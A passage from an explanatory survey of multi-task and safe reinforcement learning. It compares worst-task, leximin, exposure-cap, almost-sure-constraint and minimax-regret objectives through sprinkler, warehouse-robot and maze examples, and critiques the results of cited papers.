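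The worst-task objective counts only the lowest return, so it gives the agent no reason to collect more than that on other tasks. For example, a sprinkler that uses the nozzle two thirds of the time and waters south otherwise has returns of 2 and 2. It ties with the sprinkler that gets 3 and 2, because the worst return is 2 in both cases.

Leximin ordering fixes this by comparing two policies' lowest returns, then their second-lowest if those tie, and so on. The policy with the higher return at the first difference ranks higher, so (3, 2) beats (2, 2). *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines the order this way for the expected utilities of randomised choices. In a known environment, a series of linear programs can find a leximin policy. The first maximises the lowest return. Each later one holds fixed the returns that can't rise above the last maximum and maximises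 the lowest return among the remaining tasks.

Leximin solutions are harder to find with learning methods. *Lexicographic Optimization* (2024) shows that multiplicative weights, a standard method that shifts weight towards whatever is doing badly, can find a leximin solution if the learning rate suits the problem and the set of achievable results meets a stability condition. It also finds that, under a related method based on an exponential loss, different components of the solution can converge at vastly different rates.

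### Worst on average, or worst in every run?

The sprinkler could reach its expected returns of 4/3 in several ways. For example, it could pick a field at random at each step, or pick one at random at the start of each run and water only that field. The second method leaves one field dry in every run.

The worst-task objective is the *minimum of the expected returns*, which averages each task's return over runs and then takes the minimum across tasks. The *expected minimum* takes the minimum across tasks in each run and then averages over runs. A still stricter score takes the minimum at every step. The table gives all three for a run of three equally weighted steps, again per step.

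| Policy | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum | Minimum at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always water north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always split | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Draw one field for the whole run (north with probability 1/3) | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw a field at each step (north with probability 1/3) | 4/3 | 0.74 | 0 |
| South, north, south | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

The expected minimum is never above the minimum of the expected returns, because the lowest return in a run is at most that run's return on any given task. The fixed schedule makes the two equal here. When runs last only one step, no schedule is possible, and splitting maximizes the expected minimum while the random mixture maximizes the minimum of the expected returns. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) likewise notes that mixtures beat options like splitting on expected returns, but that such options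 are worth finding for a user who wants a deterministic policy and judges each run separately.

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, score each run separately because otherwise a policy can count as fair when it is unfair in every episode. By contrast, *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports Roijers and colleagues' advice to average first if the policy will run many times and its returns accumulate across episodes. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on whether a good run can make up for a bad one. If each run is a day and the same two farmers use the sprinkler all summer, a dry day matters little, but if each run is a whole growing season, water in a later run comes too late to save the crop.

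One application may need more than one timescale. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, imagine a company that assigns three workers to three jobs involving toxic substances. In their model, harm rises sharply around a dose of 25 in a day, and also around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 a day on the most toxic job, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over a 30-day month. The next most skilled worker would take in about 28 in a day on the same job, which is above the daily threshold. Scheduling by daily doses alone or monthly totals alone will miss one of the two dangers.

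All of this assumes that the agent earns a return on every task in the same run. If each run contains only one task, as when a robot arm opens a drawer in one run and presses a button in the next, we can't take the minimum across tasks in each run and then average it. The natural choice is then the minimum of the tasks' expected returns.

### Which methods optimise which

Papers on "max-min" reinforcement learning have used both objectives, the minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum. Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025) sort the main papers by objective in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*. Their algorithms, ERAM and ARAM, maximize the minimum of expected returns, as does Park and colleagues' earlier method. GGF-PPO, a 2020 method, in effect does too, because each update improves the task with the lowest estimated return. Its companion, GGF-DQN, maximizes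 the expected minimum. Byeon and colleagues group GGF-DQN with Fan and colleagues' work and a follow-up by Peng and Fain, although Fan and colleagues mainly study a different measure of welfare, the geometric mean of the returns.

Byeon and colleagues say these methods use the expected minimum to simplify the problem. That may be true of GGF-DQN, but it fits Fan and colleagues' choice poorly, because scoring each run makes exact optimisation harder. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected geometric mean. An efficient method does exist for the geometric mean of the expected returns. The expected minimum has the same difficulty as the expected geometric mean. The earlier agent that uses two buttons to divide a list of numbers between two tasks is an example. It can make its expected costs equal by tossing a coin, but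 each run still divides the numbers in one particular way. Randomising therefore can't make the expected value of the larger cost lower than the best division does, and finding that division is NP-hard.

One of the examples used to motivate the minimum of expected returns also doesn't match that objective. Park et al. and Byeon et al. both describe a cloud-computing job that must wait for its slowest subtask. Suppose a job has two independent subtasks, each of which takes 1 or 9 minutes with equal probability. Each subtask takes 5 minutes on average, but the job takes 7 on average, because it is slow whenever either subtask is. Someone who wants jobs to finish sooner should minimise the expected maximum time rather than the larger of the two average times.

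The quality of the algorithm can matter more than the exact objective. Byeon and colleagues compared several methods by their minimum expected return in three traffic-light tests, where returns are negative waiting times. GGF-DQN, which aims at the expected minimum, did worse than Park and colleagues' method in the symmetric test (−1,838 against −1,681) but better in the two tests with uneven traffic (−3,053 against −3,510, and −17,792 against −23,663). ERAM and ARAM did better than both in all three tests. In the maze, Park and colleagues found that a similar method aimed at the expected minimum did worse on its worst task than ordinary average-reward training (0.60 against 0.76). They attribute this to the learning signal, because if all value estimates start at zero, the minimum stays at zero until the agent has collected both types of item, which rarely happens early in training.

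### Copies of a task

If the designer lists the south-field task twice, watering north and watering south both have a mean reward of 4/3 over the three tasks. With a third copy, the mean is 1.5 for watering south and 1 for watering north, so the average-reward agent waters only the south field. The worst-task policy doesn't change, because repeating a number in a list never changes the minimum.

The worst-task objective ignores how many copies of a task there are, which can be an advantage. A collection of tasks may contain near-copies only because they were easy to make, and the number of copies then sets the average-reward agent's priorities. Correcting the weights by hand may only move the problem. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a delivery company's agent neglects some locations, so the engineers raise the rewards there, and the agent neglects others instead. Even exactly the right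 weights may fail to produce the worst-task policy. But the number of copies sometimes carries important information. If three families live off the south field and one off the north, the average should count the south field three times, while the worst-task objective ignores how many families depend on each field.

Copying a task doesn't affect the worst-task objective, but how the designer divides the work into tasks does, because a good result can offset a bad one within the same task but not in another task. If the designer lists a single task, "water the fields", with the mean of the two payoffs as its reward, the worst-task policy maximizes that mean and the south field goes dry again. Byeon and colleagues run two uneven traffic tests, one with a return for each of four roads and the other with a return for each of sixteen lanes. With one return per road, short waits in a road's other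 lanes can offset a long wait in one lane.

### When the agent knows which task it has

Suppose only one field has a crop each season, and the sprinkler receives a signal identifying that field. It waters the field with the crop, for a return of 4 in north seasons and 2 in south seasons. This policy has both the highest mean return, 3, and the highest worst return, 2.

The same holds for any set of tasks that come one at a time, if the agent sees a task label and can store a separate rule for each label in a table. The return J_i on task i then depends only on the rule for label i, so a single policy can reach the best possible return, J_i*, on every task. Any policy that falls short on even one task has a lower mean, so a policy that maximises the mean must reach J_i* on every task. Its worst return is therefore the smallest of the J_i*, and no policy can have a higher worst return.

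A policy that maximizes the worst return need not maximize the average. The sprinkler could water north only half the time in the north seasons, which would lower its return there to 2 but leave its worst return at 2. With a label and an unlimited table, the average is therefore the better objective, because maximizing it gives the best worst case without giving up return on the other tasks.

The argument holds only if the mean is at its maximum. If the mean over k tasks is ε below its maximum, a single task may be as much as kε below its own maximum. MetaWorld-MT50, a robotics benchmark that Corrado and colleagues use, has 50 tasks. If all 50 are solvable, an agent with an average success rate of 98% may still fail one of them every time.

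The two objectives conflict, then, only if something stops the agent from treating each task separately. The task label may be missing, though this matters less if the agent can work out the task. For example, a sprinkler that observes its reward can identify the season by watering north once, because the reward is 4 in a north season and 0 in a south season. In other cases no label could help because all the tasks count at once, as they do for a traffic light that serves four roads with the same signals.

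Limited network capacity has a similar effect. If a network is too small to hold a good rule for each task, some tasks must share a rule, and improving one may harm another. In the extreme case, a network that can't use the label faces the original sprinkler problem again.

Data may also be limited, which is the cause Corrado and colleagues emphasise. Standard training gives each task the same number of interactions, which is too many for the easy tasks and too few for the hard ones. Suppose there are 1,000 practice runs, an easy task needs 100 of them and a hard task needs 800. An equal split gives each task 500, which leaves the hard task unsolved although the budget is enough for both. The finished agent faces no trade-off between these tasks. Focusing on the worst task is useful here for deciding what to practise next, even for someone who cares only about the average.

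### The case for each objective

When there is a trade-off, choosing between the two objectives resembles an old debate in welfare economics, with people in place of tasks. The average corresponds to utilitarian welfare, which counts everyone's gains equally, and the worst task to egalitarian welfare, which depends on whoever is worst off. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) argue that the utilitarian sum may sacrifice some users for overall efficiency and that the egalitarian minimum often leads to inefficient results.

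They want a measure of welfare to meet three conditions. Efficiency means that raising one person's return without lowering anyone else's counts as better. Impartiality means that swapping people's names changes nothing. Equity, or the Pigou–Dalton principle, means that moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, by less than the gap between them, counts as better. The average fails on equity because such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. The plain minimum fails on efficiency, as in the nozzle example, and on equity, because it ignores transfers between people who are both above the minimum. Leximin meets all three.

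That isn't enough to decide in favour of leximin, because the equity condition covers only transfers that keep the total the same, and real trade-offs usually change it. Going from always watering north to the worst-task policy takes 8/3 from one field and gives 4/3 to the other. The three conditions don't determine whether that trade is worth making.

A utilitarian can argue for the average-reward policy. Someone with an even chance of being given either field expects a return of 2 if the sprinkler always waters north, but only 4/3 under the worst-task policy. An egalitarian will reply that this ignores how bad it is to get nothing. Fan and colleagues make a similar complaint about equal weights, which rank returns of 10 and 0 for two users above returns of 4 and 4. The utilitarian can answer that if the first few units of water matter more than the rest, we can adjust each field's return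 to reflect that before averaging. Maximizing the average of the returns' square roots, for example, means watering north two thirds of the time, so both fields get some water. This answer is weaker when no amount of success elsewhere can compensate for a failure, as when a car can park well but can't brake.

When the tasks are not people, the better argument for the worst-task objective is that the designer may not know which tasks will come up. The worst-task sprinkler gets 4/3 per step whatever the mix of tasks, and always watering north does better only if task 1 makes up more than a third of the mix. A designer who has no idea of the mix might sensibly choose the guaranteed 4/3, but if the designer knows the mix is even, that choice gives up an average of 2/3 of a point per step for no benefit.

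Protecting the worst task can also sacrifice almost all of the average reward. If the payoff for watering north rises from 4 to 400, the worst-task sprinkler waters north only one step in 201, which keeps the two returns equal, and its mean return is 1.99. Always watering north has a mean return of 200, and it does better on average unless task 1 makes up less than 1/201 of the task mix.

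## What changes when the worst case is exposure to danger regions?

Peak risk can also rank policies by the places they visit. Zhang and colleagues list this version alongside the worst-task objective. A policy's score is the largest of its exposures λ(S₁), …, λ(S_m), where each exposure is the share of discounted time the agent spends in one danger region. Minimising this score reduces exposure to whichever region the agent visits most, but doesn't directly limit its total time in danger. With ten separate regions and a peak of 6%, an agent could spend up to 60% of its discounted time in danger.

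Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry parcels past a wet ramp and a forklift lane. It has three possible routes:

| Route | Exposure to ramp | Exposure to lane | Peak | Total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp route | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Long route | 6% | 6% | 6% | 12% | 8 |
| Lane route | 2% | 16% | 16% | 18% | 20 |

The ramp route has the lowest total exposure and the long route has the lowest peak. The right choice depends on whether the exposures damage the same part. If damp on the ramp rusts the wheels and fumes in the lane clog a filter, each part wears out separately, and the peak is a sensible measure. If both places fill the same filter with dust, the exposures add up, and the total is a better measure.

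A designer could instead cap the exposure to each region and maximise the return within those caps. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward subject to limits on expected costs. Caps of 3% on the ramp and 20% on the lane allow only the lane route. Caps of 10% on both allow the ramp route and the long route, and the robot takes the ramp route because it earns more. Minimising the peak exposure would lead to the long route even if an exposure of 10% did no harm.

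Zhang and colleagues' log-barrier risk is different again. It asks the agent to spend more than a share 1 − δ of its time in a safe set. If everything outside the ramp and the lane is safe, the risk is

ρ(λ) = −log(δ − total exposure).

With δ = 20%, this is 2.3 for the ramp route, 2.5 for the long route and 3.9 for the lane route, so on its own it ranks the routes by total exposure. Unlike a cap, it penalises the robot increasingly as the robot approaches the limit. Subtracting ρ from the return favours the lane route, and subtracting 10ρ favours the ramp route. The paper's barrier for task requirements works with any positive weight c on risk if some policy strictly meets the requirements, although the paper states this only for a large enough c. A larger c only keeps the agent further from the limit.

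### Caps and penalties

Capping every region's exposure at b is the same as capping peak risk at b, because the largest exposure is at most b exactly when every exposure is. If the caps b_j differ, dividing each exposure by its cap turns the condition into max over j of λ(S_j)/b_j ≤ 1. Each cap is linear in λ, so the problem remains a linear program.

The caution problem uses a penalty c·ρ(λ) instead of a cap. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues), which presents a method for adding new risk limits to trained agents, describes the penalised problem as a relaxation of the capped one. As c rises, the peak risk of the best policy can only fall or stay the same, but it may fall in jumps and skip the level the designer wanted.

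If the robot must pick one of its three routes and c is the penalty per percentage point of peak exposure, it takes the lane route when c is below 1.2 and the long route when c is above 1.2. No value of c makes the ramp route best, although it is best under a 10% cap on peak exposure.

Most of this problem goes away if the robot may choose its route at random before each run, because the set of achievable exposures and returns is then convex. Taking the ramp route with probability 7/12 and the lane route otherwise gives an exposure of 6.7% to each region and a return of 14.2. This is the best policy for any c between 0.625 and 9.25. Under a 10% cap, the best policy takes the ramp route with probability 3/8 and the lane route with probability 5/8, for a return of 16.25. That policy also solves the penalised problem at c = 0.625, which is the extra return from each additional percentage point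 of allowed exposure. But at that value of c, always taking the lane route is equally good, with a peak exposure of 16%, and a solver might return either policy. A designer with a particular limit in mind should therefore state it as a cap.

A cap is also easier to interpret than c, which has to match the scale of the rewards. Chehade and colleagues therefore use c = 5 in one experiment and values up to a million in another.

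### Drawing and weighting the regions

If the designer divides the forklift lane into four stretches and the robot spends equal time in each, the lane route's exposure of 16% becomes four exposures of 4%, and its peak falls to 4%. The lane route now has the lowest peak of the three, although the robot behaves as before and the route's total exposure is still the highest. If the designer instead merges the ramp and the lane into one region, each route's peak equals its total exposure, and the ramp route has the lowest peak.

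As with tasks, listing the same region twice is harmless, but splitting a region can make the worst exposure look smaller. One safeguard is to list the whole lane along with its parts. A part never has more exposure than the whole, so the extra entries can't lower the score. The better rule is to put two places in the same region if time spent in either adds to the same harm.

Peak exposure also counts a minute on the ramp the same as a minute in the lane. If the ramp is ten times as harmful, the designer can multiply its exposure by ten before taking the maximum. The scores are then 100 for the ramp route, 60 for the long route and 20 for the lane route, so the lane route is best. This is equivalent to giving the ramp a cap ten times as strict. Choosing the weights requires a common scale of harm, which may be hard to agree on if one region threatens the robot and another threatens a person.

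Harm can vary within a region too. One could measure the average of a graded cost, such as speed, instead of time in the region, but an average doesn't reveal short bursts. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second for 96% of the time and at 6 for the remaining 4% has the same average speed as one that always moves at 1.2.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by limiting the conditional value at risk of the cost at a single step, weighting steps by discounted time. At a level of 10%, this is the average cost over the worst tenth of a robot's time, which is 3 for the robot that moves in bursts and 1.2 for the steady one. As the level goes to zero, the measure approaches the worst cost possible at any step, however late.

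Averaging cost over the worst tenth of the robot's time adds less when the robot is either in a danger region, at a cost of 1, or out of it, at a cost of 0. If the robot spends 4% of its time there, the worst tenth includes all of that 4%, and the average is 0.4. Limiting the average to 0.5 is therefore the same as capping exposure at 5%. Graded costs benefit from the method, but they lose convexity, so a mixture of two acceptable policies can be unacceptable. Suppose one policy has a constant cost of 1, and another has a cost of 2 for 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 1 over their worst tenth, but choosing between them by coin toss gives 1.25.

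Lee and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tests. They compared it with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained without constraints. PPO's average cost over the last ten episodes ranged from 38 to 207 across the tasks, while their agent's was zero on all four. Their agent earned less reward on three tasks (2.6 against 24.3 on the worst of them) and more on the fourth. Ten episodes without a violation are weak evidence for their conclusion that the method can strictly prevent violations. An agent that violated the constraint in a quarter of its episodes would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row without a violation. The costs in these tasks are also 0 or 1 at each step, so we learn little from these results about the benefit of treating graded costs this way.

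### Brief visits that kill

Exposure measures discounted time spent in a region, so it may be very low even when entering the region is fatal. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the robot falls down a shaft at step 100 of every run, which ends the run. Its exposure to the shaft is (1 − γ)γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37%. The long route has 6% exposure to a wet ramp, so the shaft looks far safer than the ramp by this measure. Chehade and colleagues state that exposure is not the probability of ever entering the region.

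Exposure does imply a bound on that probability, but a poor one. If the robot enters the shaft within the first H steps with probability p, its exposure is at least (1 − γ)γ^H·p. A cap of b therefore guarantees only that

p ≤ b / ((1 − γ)γ^H).

For H = 100 and a cap of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 27%. A cap of 1% guarantees nothing.

The usual fix is to make the region absorbing, so in the model the robot never leaves once it enters. All later time then counts as exposure, and a fall at step T contributes γ^T. The fall at step 100 now counts as 37%, and the bound becomes p ≤ b/γ^H, which is a hundred times tighter. A cap of 0.1% keeps the chance of a fall in the first 100 steps below 0.3%.

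*Assured RL* (2020) goes further by assigning a cost of 1 to the first damage and then moving the agent to a final state with no further cost. Without discounting, the expected total cost equals the probability of damage. One can compute this probability recursively, as the chance of damage at the next step plus the average chance from there on. A limit on it is again a limit on an expected cost, so it fits a constrained Markov decision process.

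The repair suits fatal accidents better than dangers the robot can survive. A robot trained in such a model never practises getting out of the region, because the model makes escape impossible.

A worse problem arises when several regions are fatal. Suppose one policy falls down the first shaft with probability 60% and otherwise survives, while another always falls, with equal probability down the first or second shaft. Their peak risks are 60% and 50%, so minimizing peak risk selects the policy that is certain to destroy the robot. Fatal regions should therefore count as a single region, which makes the score the probability of any fatal accident.

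### Limits that hold in every run

The limits so far apply to averages over runs, so an exposure cap above zero does not rule out a catastrophe. The agent is certain never to enter the region only if the cap is zero, because any visit with positive probability would add to λ.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a more flexible rule: no run may contain more than Δ units of damage. The paper uses an example to show how this differs from a limit on expected damage. The agent can go left, which earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right.

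That policy has to remember how much damage has occurred. An agent without memory goes left with some fixed probability, and unless that probability is zero, some runs will exceed the limit, whatever it is. For Δ = 3, an agent that goes left with probability 3/4 has an expected damage of 3, so it satisfies a limit of 3 on average damage. But it goes left more than three times with probability (3/4)⁴, so about 32% of its runs break the limit.

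Castellano and colleagues add the remaining damage budget to the state, and then a policy that looks only at the current state is enough. For each state and action they compute the smallest budget k* with which the agent can still keep within the limit:

k*(s,a) = max over possible s′ of [d(s,a,s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′,a′)].

Here d is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. We can compute k* by starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. A policy stays within the limit if it never takes an action whose k* exceeds the remaining budget. In the example, going left needs a budget of 1 and going right needs 0, so the agent has to stop going left when its budget runs out.

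The formula depends only on which moves are possible, regardless of how likely they are. This makes the rule certain but unusable in many real settings. If every action carries a one-in-a-billion chance of damage and the run has no time limit, no finite budget is enough. A designer must then accept some probability of failure or leave the rarest events out of the model.

Other work limits each step instead of the whole run, so "peak" there means the worst step, not the most-visited region. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints* (2020) gives the example of a robot whose battery limits how much energy it can use at any one time. Using less energy later doesn't make up for exceeding the limit now. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (Gattami, 2019) turns such a problem into an unconstrained one with a bounded objective.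 If some policy can satisfy the original limits, the solution to the new problem is also optimal for the original.

### Safety during training

These guarantees apply to the finished policy. An agent that doesn't know its environment may find out that an action is dangerous only by taking it. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) shows that an agent can learn which actions are safe separately from the rest of its learning, without using the rewards, and in finite expected time.

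Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on safe multi-objective learning, want every policy used in training to respect the caps. Their agent starts with a policy known to be safe. Before each episode, it proposes a new policy and calculates the highest cost that policy could have, given the data so far. If that cost is above the cap, the agent makes a weighted random choice between the new policy and the safe one.

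Suppose the cap is 5 expected steps in a danger region per episode, the safe policy spends 1 step there, and the new policy might spend as many as 9. Using each with probability 1/2 gives at most 5 expected steps. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used during training exceeds a cap on expected steps.

They call this zero constraint violation, which sounds stronger than it is. In the example, half the episodes follow a policy that may spend 9 steps in danger on average, and a single episode could spend more. The caps hold because the policy is defined to include the coin toss. This may be fine for something like motor wear, but it doesn't protect the robot from a danger it can survive only once.

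The guarantee also requires a gap between the safe policy's cost and the cap. One term in the bound on lost performance scales with the inverse square of that gap, so halving the gap quadruples the term. If the agent starts without a known safe policy, it has to find one first and may exceed the caps while searching, but the total violation stays below a constant that doesn't grow with the length of training. The paper reports no experiments.

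### Dangers named after training

The designer has to list the danger regions before training, and time the agent spends in an unlisted region adds nothing to its peak risk. Chehade and colleagues' method lets the designer name a region later without retraining. It starts with a library of trained policies and estimates each policy's risk once the new hazard is known. At every step, the agent scores each policy by its expected return on the current task minus c times its risk, then takes the highest-scoring policy's action.

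In a test with a simulated two-joint arm, this reduced the share of runs in which the arm entered a new forbidden zone from 85% to 26%. In a Safety-Gymnasium task, the share of episodes in which a robot entered a new hazard fell from 50% to 21%. A further test, with a different goal, compared the method with a version of PPO that had trained on the new task for about 40 minutes and aimed to enter the hazard in at most 10% of episodes:

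| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

PPO missed its target by a wide margin, so training with a cap doesn't ensure that the finished agent respects it. At the two lower values of c, PPO reached the goal more often than TRAM and entered the hazard less often. Chehade and colleagues' claim that neither method dominates the other is therefore true only of the last row. TRAM got below 10% only when it reached the goal in about a tenth of episodes.

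For the risk in this last comparison, Chehade and colleagues used each policy's probability of entering the hazard instead of its exposure. That avoids the problem with brief visits but still doesn't guarantee safety, because the agent switches between policies. One policy may behave dangerously in a corridor that it never enters by itself, and another may take the robot there, though both would look safe when tested separately. In single evaluations of 300 episodes, doubling c from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the share in which the robot entered the hazard from 27% to 33%. They attribute such reversals to chance and to switching between policies with similar risks.

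## What if one task is hopeless or scored on another scale?

Suppose a robot arm has to sort parcels (task A) and open a drawer (task B). Its return on A can reach 10, but the drawer sticks, so no policy gets more than 1 on B. The worst-task objective therefore ranks a policy that gets 1 on both tasks equal to one that gets 10 on A and 1 on B.

Leximin ordering breaks that tie in favour of the better sorter. But it still ranks a return of 1 on both tasks above returns of 10 on the parcels and 0.99 on the drawer, so it favours an arm that neglects the parcels to gain 0.01 on the drawer. That seems absurd if 1 is the best possible return on the drawer.

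### Units

The sprinkler has a milder form of the same problem. With payoffs of 4 on task 1 (north) and 2 on task 2 (south), the worst-task policy waters north a third of the time. If the designer measures the north field's water in half-litres instead of litres, the payoff of 4 becomes 8, and this change of units alone reduces north's share of the watering time to a fifth.

Adding a constant to one task's reward also changes the policy. Suppose task 2 gives a bonus of 2 at every step, whatever the sprinkler does. If the sprinkler waters north with probability p, the returns are now 4p and 2(1 − p) + 2, which are equal at p = 2/3. The bonus wouldn't affect average-reward training, because it adds the same amount to every policy's mean.

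Normalising the returns removes both effects:

normalised return = (J − J_low) / (J_high − J_low).

Here J_high is the best achievable return on the task, and J_low is the return of a poor policy, such as acting at random. If J_low is 0 for both fields, the sprinkler waters each field half the time and gets half of the best return on each, whatever the units of return. The arm with returns of 1 and 1 now scores 10% on A and 100% on B, so it has to work on the parcels.

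Normalising treats the full range of every task as equally important. If returns on B only vary between 0.98 and 1, a loss of 0.01 there counts as much as a loss of 5 on A. That might be right if the 0.02 separates a sterile instrument from a dirty one, but it is wrong if the difference is trivial.

Some training signals can be the same whether a model succeeds or fails. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe an example from language-model training in *Multi-Task GRPO*. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none is better than the others, so the GRPO objective is zero. A designer who used this objective to set the task weights couldn't distinguish a mastered task from a hopeless one, so Ramesh and colleagues use the average reward on each task instead.

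### Targets

Corrado and colleagues score each task by its return gap and minimise the largest gap:

g_i = max(target_i − J_i, 0).

With targets of 10 on A and 1 on B, the arm with returns of 1 and 1 has gaps of 9 and 0, so it has to improve its sorting. But if the designer doesn't know about the sticking drawer and sets a target of 10 for B as well, the gap on B is at least 9 whatever the arm does. Any return of 1 or more on A leaves a gap of 9 or less there, so returns of 1 and 1 again tie with returns of 10 and 1. Dividing each gap by its target doesn't help, because the targets are equal.

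A target that is too low also causes trouble. If the target on A is 5, training does not push the arm to score above 5. This may be intentional. When tasks conflict, Corrado and colleagues suggest lowering the targets for tasks that matter less.

Otherwise the target should be the best achievable return, which they say is rarely known in advance, so they estimate it by the highest return the agent has achieved so far. An agent stuck at a low return then appears to have met its target, and training moves on to other tasks. For tasks with a clear test of success, they instead start from a target no policy can exceed, the maximum reward per step times the maximum number of steps. They switch to the highest observed return once the agent succeeds in, say, half of its attempts. This suits a hard task the agent eventually learns. On a hopeless task the switch never happens, so the impossible target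 and the large gap remain.

### Regret

Regret on a task is the best achievable return minus the return achieved, J* − J. It is the return gap with the ideal target, so a hopeless task has little or no regret. A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over the tasks as small as possible. For the sprinkler, the regrets are 4 − 4p and 2p, which are equal at p = 2/3:

| Objective | Time spent watering north | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 |
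|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst return | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Highest worst normalised return | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest worst regret | 2/3 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Highest average return | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Adding a constant to a task's reward raises J* and J equally, so it doesn't affect regret. Units still matter, but in the opposite direction. When the north field's payoff becomes 8, the minimax-regret sprinkler waters north four fifths of the time instead of two thirds, because every loss on that field now counts twice as much.

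Regret also helps when a low score is due to luck. Suppose a forecaster must use a single number x to predict two events, one that always comes out as 1 and a fair coin that comes out as 0 or 1, with squared error as the loss. The coin's expected loss can't go below 0.25. Minimising the larger loss gives x = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both events, although the loss on the certain event is avoidable. Minimising the larger regret gives x = 0.75, with a regret of 0.0625 on each. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for one noisy and one noiseless data source, where minimising the worst loss gives a worst regret of 0.21 and minimising the worst regret gives 0.03. Wrongly labelled data has the same effect, because it keeps the loss high even when there is nothing more to learn. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess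 Risks* (2024) therefore weights each task by how far its loss is above the best achievable level.

### Estimating the best achievable return

Computing regret exactly requires an optimal policy for every task. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020) approximate that policy with extra training. Their tasks share one environment and differ only in their rewards. For example, a simulated ant must run at a different velocity in each task. The agent learns a model of the environment and uses it to plan a policy for each task. It tries that policy in the real environment, then keeps training on the task until it has a nearly optimal policy. The estimated regret is the difference between the two policies' returns, and the method searches for the task where it is largest. Lin and colleagues warn that comparing raw returns across velocities could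 mislead, because the best possible return varies from task to task.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a second agent instead. Their main agent learns to reach a goal in a maze, and an adversary places the walls. If the adversary tries to minimise the agent's return, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing. Their method, PAIRED, has the adversary maximise regret, which is zero in a sealed maze because no agent could have done better. PAIRED trains the second agent on the same mazes and estimates regret as that agent's return minus the main agent's. On an unfamiliar maze called Labyrinth, the PAIRED agent reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and 0% for agents trained on random mazes.

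This estimate can be too low or too high. If both agents fail in a difficult but solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero, so the adversary has no reason to build such mazes. Luck can make the estimate too high, because PAIRED compares the second agent's best run with the first agent's average run. If success on a task is a coin toss for any agent and each agent gets five runs, the second almost certainly succeeds at least once, while the first averages about one half. The estimated regret is then about one half, although the true regret is zero.

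*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the weak performance of regret-based training to flawed estimates of regret. In its simulated navigation tests, choosing tasks by the agent's failure rate worked well only when the experimenters excluded unsolvable tasks, because the method otherwise favoured them. So the experimenters had to know which tasks were hopeless before they could use the failure rate as a substitute for regret.

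Even exact regret doesn't help if the tasks conflict. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal at opposite ends. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in each. In every other maze, the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so regret never exceeds 0.9. An agent that fails in all these other mazes therefore has the same worst-case regret as one that solves them all, and a regret-maximising adversary never picks them for training. The paper proposes a remedy that resembles leximin: fix the agent's behaviour in any situation that can arise in the T-mazes, minimise the worst regret over the remaining mazes, and repeat.

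### Maximin return or minimax regret?

Maximising the lowest return is the older of the two rules in decision theory. Dennis and colleagues credit it to Abraham Wald and credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage. They give an example in which the rules disagree:

| | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy Y | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

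If 100 is a success and both 0 and −1 are failures, Y is clearly better, but the maximin rule picks X. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret avoids this mistake under two conditions. First, returns must fall into two groups, successes and failures, with a gap between the groups that is larger than the spread within either. Second, some policy must succeed on every task where success is possible. Every minimax-regret policy then also succeeds on all of those tasks.

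The maximin rule makes more sense when a return has an absolute meaning. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, recommend it when the agent must not fall below some level at any cost, as with casualties in surgery. They train agents to work with unfamiliar partners, where each partner is in effect a task. In one test, the agent plays three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 4 points each per round, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table gives the results with the partners used in training:

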